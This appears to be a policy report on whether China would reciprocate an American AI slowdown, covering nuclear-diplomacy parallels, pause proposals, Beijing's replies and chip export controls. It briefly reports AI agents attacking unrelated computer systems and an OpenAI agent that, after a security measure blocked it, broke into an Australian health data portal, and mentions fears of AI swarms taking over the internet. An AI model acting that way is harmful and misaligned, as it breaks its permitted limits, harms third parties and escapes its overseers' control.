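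China's objection to unequal limits was probably sincere for most of this period, and also convenient. Since about 2020, the better explanation is that China has been stalling while it builds up its arsenal. A clearer test will come as the gap with the US arsenal narrows; the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If China then proposes a limit that leaves it somewhat behind the United States, it will be much more plausible that its objection was sincere. If it insists on full parity or keeps changing its terms, it was probably stalling.

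### How far the comparison with AI holds

In AI, as in nuclear weapons, China is behind and can say that the leader should go first. But people measure the AI gap in months. To come down to China's level in nuclear weapons, the United States would have to dismantle about 3,100 warheads, while in AI it would only have to wait for China to catch up. If American companies were eight months ahead and slowed to half speed while Chinese companies carried on as before, China would catch up in 16 months.

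This makes "leader first" a much more practical demand in AI, but also much more dangerous for the United States to accept. China could reach equality within a year or two, which would remove its main objection to a limit, but it could also use that time to overtake the United States.

Nuclear diplomacy has moved too slowly to be a good precedent for AI, where a delay of months matters. Seven years passed between the first American calls for three-way talks and the promise of a dialogue in Shenzhen. The Chinese government could respond to an AI offer in good faith and at its usual speed, but too late to affect the models that prompted the offer.

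Beijing's nuclear secrecy is an unreliable guide to how much openness it would allow in AI, at least for released models. Governments own nuclear weapons, and Chinese planners have good reason to hide theirs, since an enemy that knows where the missiles are can destroy them. Companies lead AI development, and because they want customers, they publish and sell much of what they build, which outsiders can then test. Nuclear secrecy is a better guide for military AI systems and for models that companies keep to themselves. Unlike China's nuclear weapons laboratories, Chinese AI companies also have commercial reasons to resist a slowdown.

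Agreement on AI is also more likely because an AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm both countries without either government wanting it to, whereas China's nuclear weapons threaten the United States mainly if China decides to use them. Beijing therefore has a reason to restrain its own developers even if it expects no gratitude from Washington. The nearest nuclear equivalents are accidental war and the spread of weapons to other countries, the two subjects China agreed to discuss in Shenzhen while still accepting no limit on the number of its weapons.

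China has been more willing to accept rules about conduct, such as no first use, the test ban and its 2024 agreement with the United States on human control of nuclear weapons, than limits on the size of its forces. A cap on computing power resembles a limit on warheads, because it would lock in China's lag. A shared ban on one dangerous practice, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human review, is more like the test ban. China's nuclear record suggests that it would be more likely to accept the shared ban than the cap. Accepting the ban would be good evidence of sincerity only if Chinese developers were already using the practice or about to, and if inspectors could tell whether they had stopped.

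## The AI offers made so far and their terms

Most Western proposals to slow AI together with China were written to persuade Washington, rival companies or the American public, and hardly any came from people who could promise a foreign government anything. Chinese officials have therefore mostly been reacting to essays, which limits what their answers can reveal. The terms still matter, because a real American offer would probably borrow from them and because, as China's nuclear diplomacy shows, a refusal means little when the terms are unequal.

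### Pauses that begin only when everyone stops

Anthropic risked nothing by suggesting a joint suspension in June 2026. The suspension depended on major companies in several countries agreeing to stop together, according to *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA.

This is a conditional pledge in outline, but it would be hard to use as a test of Beijing. The parties are companies, so there is nothing for a Chinese ministry to accept. Any company could also block the pause. If five companies had to agree and each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, the pause would begin only about a third of the time. A failure would be weak evidence about the Chinese government, because any one company could have caused it.

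In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, proposed a draft international agreement between governments. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban research that leads towards superintelligence and training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Lifland cites the draft as one possible model for a slowdown deal.

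The MIRI limit is low enough to stop leading Chinese developers as well as American ones, so China would give up something real by accepting it. But the limit is so strict that a government could want milder restraint on both sides and still refuse. David Krueger, an AI researcher, has suggested a sequence of conditional pauses instead, which would let each side see how the other behaved in one pause before agreeing to the next.

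### Preparing to make an offer

More than 1,300 employees signed the July 2026 pacing letter, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. They asked for the means to slow down later. IFP turned this request into recommendations that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability, and to prepare ways of verifying a deal. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on verification. The Center for American Progress also wanted the two governments to explore pacing in the dialogue planned for September.

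None of this preparatory work is a pledge or an opening step, because nobody slows down. It could still improve a later test more than better wording would. In the worked example in the section on signalling theory, a Chinese match was worthless as evidence when inspections were poor, but it raised the chance that China was sincere from 50% to 89% when they were good. China's participation in the preparatory work would be weak evidence of sincerity, since an insincere government would also like to learn how the Americans plan to monitor it.

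### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September 2026 essay is the most detailed proposal from the head of a frontier company. He said he wrote it because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of AI agents, in an incident involving OpenAI, had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

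In the first step, each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic adopted this step on its own and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

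Admitting evaluators means Anthropic gives up some secrecy, but it does not slow the company down, so it is not an act of restraint. Amodei values the step mainly because it would make later promises to slow down verifiable. That works well between American companies but would work less well with China, because Beijing would have doubts about reports from evaluators whom an American company had let in, and Washington would have the same doubts about evaluators in Chinese laboratories.

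The second step is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, since some forms of coordination are legally difficult. China takes no part in this step, so Amodei capped how much the democracies should slow down. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a critical commentary, quotes him as saying the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

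The ceiling is simple to calculate if the lead is measurable in months. Suppose the lead is *L* months and American companies cut their speed to a fraction *r* of what it was, while China carries on. China draws level after

*L* / (1 − *r*) months.

In the earlier example of an eight-month lead, China caught up in 16 months when the Americans slowed to half speed. It would need 32 months if they slowed to three-quarters speed and eight if they stopped. In each case the Americans gain eight extra months before reaching any given level of capability. Amodei hoped for "even an extra year or two". If the lead is shorter than that, democracies cannot gain that much time by themselves under his own rule.

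The third step is meant to go further. In Amodei's summary, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". His summary includes no date and no limit for China to match.

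Amodei paired this with measures against China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wanted action against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

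These demands are more consistent than they look, because if slowing down is safe only while the United States stays ahead, a longer lead means it can safely slow down for longer. Chip controls that added six months to the lead would allow six more months of safety work. But the same reasoning makes the plan unattractive to Beijing, which would be asked to join a slowdown that Amodei says would not sacrifice the American lead. Beijing would also face the chip controls whether or not it joined.

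*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) identifies another weakness in the ceiling by asking what a lead in AI consists of. One country may have the best model while the other uses more AI in its factories, and a new release can change which country is ahead within a month. American officials could therefore disagree about how much slowing the lead allowed. Chinese officials would find it even harder to tell whether the Americans had slowed as much as they said they could.

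Amodei was more confident about a narrower deal. According to Shultz, he said in a CBS News interview after the essay that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons for terrorism. Such a treaty would be useful, but China would have good reasons to sign it regardless of its views on pacing, so it would be a poor test of China's intentions.

Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, formerly head of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed with Amodei's essay. Their agreement made an industry slowdown more plausible, but the third step was still not an offer.

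### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei's second essay, of 30 November 2026, was mainly about American law. He proposed five elements for a bill: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier development more generally. The bill would let the government block both the release of dangerous models and their use inside the company that developed them.

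The speed limit is the easiest element for another country to copy. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, alongside its delay of at least six weeks in pretraining. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to slow progress more than the pretraining delay if Anthropic keeps it up.

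Both measures involve some restraint, and Anthropic took them without waiting for a rival to do the same. But it aimed them at American lawmakers and did not make the next measure depend on a Chinese response. Outsiders would also have found it hard to tell whether a Chinese company had matched the delay. Anthropic's delay is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to impose on everyone, which may indicate how much restraint it thinks it can exercise alone.

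Amodei wrote little about China in the essay. He briefly restated his third step and backed three export-control bills, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Lifland thinks this gives China too small a role. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small", and he seemed to Lifland to believe that a domestic slowdown could achieve this. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and that an international deal is therefore probably necessary. That explains the AI Futures Project's much bolder plan to pause first and negotiate afterwards. An offer to China is a useful addition to domestic law if one extra year is enough, but if safety requires ten years, the offer becomes the main policy and a failed test is a disaster.

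They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block models whose capabilities had outpaced their safety measures, while Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. An advantage of a cap in a deal with China is that both governments can write down the same number, whereas they could honestly disagree about whether a model's safety measures have kept up with its capabilities. A cap would still raise the problem of China's lower starting point.

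On 6 December, Amodei ruled out an American pause without China and described a slowdown he considered more realistic. The Express Tribune reports that he expected democracies to adopt controls, including export measures that constrain China, while China limited its own development because AI threatened the Communist Party. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he preferred this to an agreed pause, which he doubted could last.

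He expects each side to slow down for its own reasons, without exchanging promises, and the United States to also use its laws to slow China down. This might work, but it would not reveal whether China would reciprocate American restraint. If Chinese development slowed, American officials would have to determine whether Beijing had chosen caution or had run short of chips.

### What Washington has said and offered

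The Trump administration has given two different reasons for not slowing down. In September Bessent said that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", which is how a distrustful government reasons in an assurance game. His remark implies that a pause might be acceptable if China could be trusted to join. Five days later, ABC News reports, President Donald Trump played down calls for a slowdown, pointed out that the United States was ahead of China and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". That is closer to how a player reasons in a prisoner's dilemma.

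Chinese officials can't safely conclude much from either remark. Bessent's argument is convenient for a government that has no wish to pause, because it puts the blame on China. But he seems to have taken the danger seriously for some time. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion column from May 2026, reports that he named weaponisation and runaway AI as the two risks that Trump and Xi Jinping needed to address.

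The two governments have since made modest progress. After Xi's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and that China's short account of the meeting gave little further detail.

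Neither the hotline nor the guardrails, as the Americans described them, would make the pace of American AI development depend on China's, so neither is a formal conditional offer on frontier development. Amodei's comment in December that "we should try" to bring China into a pause suggests that he knew of no such offer. Washington could have made one in private, and if it did, Beijing's reply would be much better evidence of China's intentions than anything its spokesmen have said about Amodei.

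Congress has considered restraints on Americans and restrictions on China, mostly in separate bills. Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence in September, with 20-year prison sentences for people who worked on it, according to Smith. Sanders has since introduced the bill, which has not become law. A ban that applied regardless of what China did would be strong evidence of American sincerity, but it would do little to limit American losses, because companies could not resume work until Congress repealed it. The three export-control bills that Amodei supports protect the American lead but offer China nothing for slowing down.

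### Backing an offer with a threat

In October 2026, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed that Washington offer to slow down together with China and threaten restrictions that would hold China back if it refused. They argue that because China will not accept permanent second place, the United States must be ready to threaten this "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

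Under Amodei's plan, by contrast, accepting would not free China from export controls, because he would keep them in place while seeking cooperation. A threat of restrictions gives Beijing a reason to accept an offer only if accepting prevents them.

But a threat also changes what the official can infer from an acceptance. The table below adds a credible threat to the step from the earlier worked example that requires a sacrifice and is checked. The official starts with the same estimates, including a 50% chance that China is sincere, and the new numbers are also invented.

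| | Offer alone | Offer with a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sincere, trusting government matches | 70% | 90% |
| Chance that a sincere, distrustful government matches | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that an insincere government matches | 5% | 40% |
| Overall chance of a match | 22.5% | 55% |
| Chance that China is sincere, after a match | 89% | 64% |
| Chance that China is sincere, after a refusal | 39% | 33% |

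The threat makes a match more than twice as likely, but the match is weaker evidence of sincerity because more insincere governments give in. Washington would have to keep inspecting and maintain the threat for as long as it wanted the deal to last. That may be acceptable if the main aim is to slow AI down, but the arrangement is poorly suited to finding out whether China can be trusted with a larger agreement that is harder to check.

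The threat could also fail. A distrustful government might take it as proof that the United States wants to hold China down, and then the 50% in the table would be far too high. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Throttling China would widen the American lead and could increase this danger. A threat is safest when it is specific, when China can easily avoid the penalty, and when the deal gives China a way out of second place.

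### Pledges, opening steps and the rest

The next table sorts the proposals by Osgood's rules for an opening step and by whether American restraint waits for China's.

| Proposal | Addressed to | What America loses if China does nothing | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025 | Governments | Nothing, since the deal needs China | Conditional pledge, if Washington adopted it |
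| Anthropic's global pause, June 2026 | AI companies in several countries | Nothing | Conditional pledge in outline |
| Employees' pacing letter, July 2026 | US government | Nothing | Neither |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators, September 2026 | American companies and governments | Some company secrecy | Neither |
| Amodei's pacing among democracies, September 2026 | Democratic governments and their companies | Up to the whole American lead | Neither, since China has no part in it |
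| Amodei's coordination with China, September 2026 | US and other democratic governments | Nothing | Conditional pledge without terms |
| Goldstein and Salib's offer with a threat, October 2026 | US government | The cost of carrying out the threat | Conditional pledge with a penalty for refusal |
| Trump's "joint guardrails", November 2026 | Xi Jinping | Unclear | Neither so far |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay, November 2026 | American lawmakers and companies | A little of one company's progress | Neither, but close to an opening step |
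| AI Futures Project's pause before talks, December 2026 | US government | All progress missed while talks last | Opening step, but far larger than Osgood advised |

The guardrails are the only item in the table that an American president has discussed with China's leader, and they have the vaguest terms. The proposals with clearer terms came from people who could not commit the United States to them.

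Amodei's waiting period would need the fewest changes to become an opening step in Osgood's sense. If Congress made it law, with an expiry date and an invitation to Beijing to match it, it would closely resemble the 60-day rule in the first section. But a waiting period is difficult to check from outside, because inspectors would have to know when a model was finished and what its developer was using it for. China would need to let in something like embedded evaluators for a matching waiting period to mean much, and Washington would have to decide beforehand whose evaluators it would believe.

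## How Beijing has answered, and what silence or refusal shows

Beijing has dismissed calls from the heads of American AI companies to slow down, but it has agreed with the US government to hold talks, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. No American president has publicly offered China a mutual slowdown, so the dismissals are weak evidence of how Beijing would answer one.

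### From Geneva to Lima

*世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV (央视新闻), gives the official Chinese chronology of the US-China government talks on AI. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2023 to start them. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and global governance. That November, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and both countries should develop military AI prudently.

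The Lima agreement was an easy promise to make, because neither government is likely to have wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear launch, and outsiders cannot check whether either has kept its word. But it showed that Beijing would join Washington in endorsing a specific limit on AI when the limit was the same for both.

The Geneva talks did not become routine. CCTV's chronology lists no second session, and Donald Trump and Xi had to agree to government talks again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The United States had changed presidents in between, so the gap is not clearly China's fault.

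### The answers to the slowdown calls

Dario Amodei published his pacing essay on Saturday 12 September 2026. The Global Times replied on Sunday with an editorial that called it a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector, according to ABC News.

Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded on Monday that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would serve no one's interest, and that all parties should promote "open and inclusive development" of AI. Guo criticised the tone of an American debate, but he did not say that China would keep going if the United States slowed, or that the dangers were imaginary. Most coverage treated his remarks as a refusal to slow down, though Amodei had proposed no specific terms for him to reject.

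The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan observed that the ministry had treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. The ministry was already in a related dispute with three US security agencies, which had accused Chinese developers a few days earlier of extracting capabilities from American models. It had called the claims groundless and said that the United States wanted a monopoly.

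Two weeks later, Guo sounded quite different. On 28 September he said that China was willing to continue exchanges with the United States through the government AI dialogue "and other channels", but that he wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for global governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). By then Xi had been to Washington, and Guo was discussing an agreement between governments.

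### The September agreement

Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI shortly before the summit. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi's state visit then produced eight outcomes, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) prints in full. In the seventh, the two governments agreed to establish an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a "communication channel for AI incidents".

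*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both the American and Chinese versions. They match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by" November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. The discrepancy is trivial, but it is a reason for some caution about American accounts of what China has agreed to.

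Berkowitz also points out that neither government said which incidents would justify using the channel. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, Washington might consider it a routine security failure, while Beijing might expect a call within the hour.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent and the Chinese government described the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November differently. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements.

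The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but it doesn't mention military decisions.

| | Bessent | Official Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Something the presidents agreed | Something Xi said the countries should do |
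| Scope | Military decisions | All AI |
| Specific limit | No major military operation without a human involved | None |

Xinhua did report that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, so its writers used the word where they thought it applied. Xi's remark was not new. Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reported that he had told Trump in September that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control.

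Bessent may have described a friendly exchange as an agreement, or Beijing may have preferred not to publicise a limit on its armed forces. The first seems somewhat more likely, because Beijing publicised the similar agreement in Lima. Even if Bessent was exactly right, the agreement would not matter much, because a government could keep this promise without changing anything. An officer who takes five seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by a machine is "involved". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

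### Did the November dialogue happen?

On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still due a week later, and that public statements did not reveal who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

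By early December, neither government seems to have announced a separate session or published any result from one. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. Kalaycı (2026), in *Xi ve Trump, Shenzhen'de AI İşbirliğini Görüştü*, reported that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders discussed the safe development of AI but made no concrete progress on technological cooperation. If there was no session, its absence reveals little about China, since either government could have caused the delay.

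It is also unclear whether the incident channel is operating. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, said in CCTV's October programme that he understood it was already running. In a speech five weeks later, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it.

### Whose answers count

The September outcomes deserve the most weight as a record of what Beijing accepts, because both governments published nearly identical texts. Xi's remarks are good evidence of official priorities, but they commit China to nothing specific. A spokesperson's reply at a press briefing is also official, but the ministry can abandon that position at any time, as Guo's change of tone showed.

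State media show which arguments the authorities are content to see in print. They are a poor guide to what the leadership would accept in a negotiation. Scholars cannot commit the government, but they often spell out objections that officials leave vague, which helps anyone drafting an offer. Developers speak for their own commercial interests.

The most detailed Chinese academic analysis of a conditional pause is Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Its five authors doubted that anyone could verify a pause, because a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre and no independent body exists to check. They also thought that AI would pass through several generations while governments negotiated, and that a pause among leading companies would not cover thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source projects.

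Their other objections concerned Anthropic. It had filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation of $965 billion, three days before it proposed the pause, and it released two new models five days afterwards. Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. They also cited press reports that Anthropic had sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. In their view, a company this close to the American state could not credibly lead an international pause, and no company could sustain one without governments to enforce it.

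An offer from Washington would answer the objections about Anthropic's share sale and its lack of authority, but not the one about verification, and it might deepen the suspicion about intelligence work. The paper also states that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". If Chinese officials believe that, they will assume any American offer is a trick, even if they would like a deal.

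The researchers quoted in the Global Times were blunter. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted by Qi, predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Within eleven weeks, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, which proved Ma at least partly wrong. The delay was short, but it should make his argument a little less persuasive in Beijing.

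Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told Qi that Americans always assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". He added that no country can handle AI alone and that the major economies need to coordinate. A distrustful government that wanted restraint could easily hold both views.

### Six explanations

Each explanation for Beijing's refusal or silence should leave other traces.

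| Explanation | What else we should see | What we see |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference to the risk | Few warnings from senior officials | Warnings from Xi and the state security minister |
| Distrust | Requests for proof, and interest in low-risk steps | Low-risk steps, but no official request for proof |
| The offer came from a company | A warmer answer to Washington | A warmer answer, but to a much easier request |
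| Terms that fix China in second place | Complaints about inequality, and agreement to measures that don't affect the ranking | Both |
| Waiting for a better price | A counter-demand, at least in private | No known demand tied to a slowdown |
| Slow decision-making | Vague early answers and firmer ones later | Vague answers and slow talks so far |

Indifference to AI risk is the least convincing explanation for Beijing's silence or refusal. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for China to work faster on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Paul Triolo, an adviser on technology policy quoted by Forlini, said before the September summit that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety". CCTV has also reported AI accidents to its domestic audience in some detail. Its October programme described how an OpenAI agent, blocked by a security measure in June,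 broke into an Australian government health institute's data portal. OpenAI did not notice until August and informed the Australians in September. The programme also covered a US Navy patrol that prepared to board a merchant ship after an AI-assisted report misidentified the ship's cargo.

Both accidents involved American AI, so the programme would also suit a government that only wanted to make American technology look dangerous. China has regulated public generative AI services since 2023, but largely to censor what they produce, which is not evidence that Beijing worries about losing control of AI.

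A government can also worry about AI without thinking that a slowdown is the remedy. It would then favour testing, incident alerts and human control, but oppose slowing development in general. This position is very close to what Beijing has said and accepted, and it fits the record at least as well as any explanation in the table. Such a government would reject an American offer to slow down even if it trusted Washington completely.

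Beijing may well distrust Washington, but its public complaints about American motives are weak evidence of this, because they are easy to make and an insincere government would make them too. Better evidence would be a Chinese official explaining what would make an American promise believable, such as inspections or a law passed by Congress. The Fudan paper mentioned verification, but none of the official replies in September did. Beijing's own proposals for governing AI contain some conditions, but none that directly addresses what would make an American promise believable.

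Guo's two statements give some support to the third explanation, that Beijing dismissed the calls because they came from companies. But in the first he was responding to a call to slow AI down, and in the second to an agreement to talk, which is far easier to accept. The commerce ministry's reply also weakens the explanation, because it treated Amodei's essay as American policy and did not suggest that Washington should make the offer itself.

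China's position behind the United States explains more of Beijing's response than distrust does. Everything Beijing has agreed to leaves unchanged which country is ahead, and officials objected most strongly to the essay that paired a slowdown with an American lead. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a "once-in-a-lifetime chance" to change the technological balance of power. US chip controls feed both this objection and Chinese distrust, but the two problems need different solutions. Inspections would reassure a government that feared cheating, but not one that expected the Americans to comply and still objected to remaining behind.

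If Beijing were waiting for a better offer, the AI talks would be a convenient place to ask for one, because they began inside the trade consultations, where negotiators already exchange tariff cuts for purchases. Chinese leaders do sometimes say what they want in return, as they did in Shenzhen over nuclear weapons, if Trump's account is right. No similar demand in return for an AI slowdown has become public, though a private one could easily have stayed secret.

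Slow decision-making cannot explain why the September replies were hostile, but it makes them less informative. Guo answered two days after Amodei published, and one of those days was a Sunday. The leadership had almost certainly not debated a mutual slowdown by then, so Guo was probably repeating a standard line. EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026) reports that another spokesperson, Mao Ning, was still calling in general terms for international cooperation on AI governance in mid-November. If slowness is the main explanation, a more definite position should appear over the coming months. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

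Unequal terms and distrust probably explain most of the hostility. But an insincere government set on catching up would also have dismissed the essay, agreed to talks and endorsed human control, since none of these steps would have slowed its developers. Beijing's record suggests that it is probably not indifferent, but doesn't show that it would hold back.

### Washington refused too

On the day Guo complained of fear-mongering, Trump wrote that the only "guardrails" the United States needed were a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Forlini reports that he also told an audience, through the Nvidia chief executive's phone, that "whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress". At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

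If Guo's remark proves that China is racing, Trump's is stronger evidence that the United States is too, because Trump was the president and answered the question, while Guo was a spokesman who avoided it. If Beijing had welcomed Amodei's essay, it would have accepted an offer that the American government had just disowned.

The September replies should barely change anyone's mind about whether China is sincere. The official in the section on signalling theory starts with a 50% chance that it is, split evenly between a trusting government and a distrustful one. If a trusting government would dismiss a foreign company's essay 80% of the time, and a distrustful or insincere one would do so 95% of the time, the dismissal lowers the chance that China is sincere from 50% to 48%. In the earlier example, the refusal of a real and demanding offer lowered it to 39%. The 80% and 95% figures are invented,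 but it is hard to see why the two rates should differ much, since any government might dismiss a foreign executive who also wants to restrict its access to chips.

Washington could have asked Beijing directly and privately in the new dialogue, with almost nothing to lose, whether it would match a specific limit. When Bessent set out his expectations for Shenzhen, he mentioned testing, incident alerts and human control, but not the pace of development.

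## How US chip export controls affect the way China reads offers

American limits on selling AI chips to China make it easy for Beijing to see an offer to slow AI development as containment, though its public willingness to cooperate on AI safety has tracked the timing of summits more closely than changes in the controls. Washington hasn't offered a mutual slowdown, but the controls would probably matter most for that kind of offer, because slowing down without access to the best chips could keep China behind permanently.

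### The controls since October 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, has expanded them "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most of the reversals came in 2025. Feith, a former White House official who wants stricter controls, recounts the reversals in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026).

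| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Wider limits, which catch chips that Nvidia had designed to stay under the old ones | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip exports worldwide | Tighter |
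| April 2025 | Ban on the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump approves sales of the H200, a more powerful chip | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing of H200 sales begins | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

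Some of the loosening was accidental. Feith says that when Washington dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it, subsidiaries of Chinese companies in countries such as Malaysia could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are too advanced for sale to China. The Commerce Department closed that gap on 31 May 2026.

The November rule deals mainly with rented computing. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is low, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies there.

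The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent had been promoting the AI dialogue with China nine days earlier, so Chinese officials could not easily dismiss the rule as the work of an agency that opposed the talks.

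### What China has bought under licence

China has bought few chips under the new licences. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. In the next quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). The company then stopped shipping them without explaining why. The total for the two quarters is therefore less than $3.3 billion.

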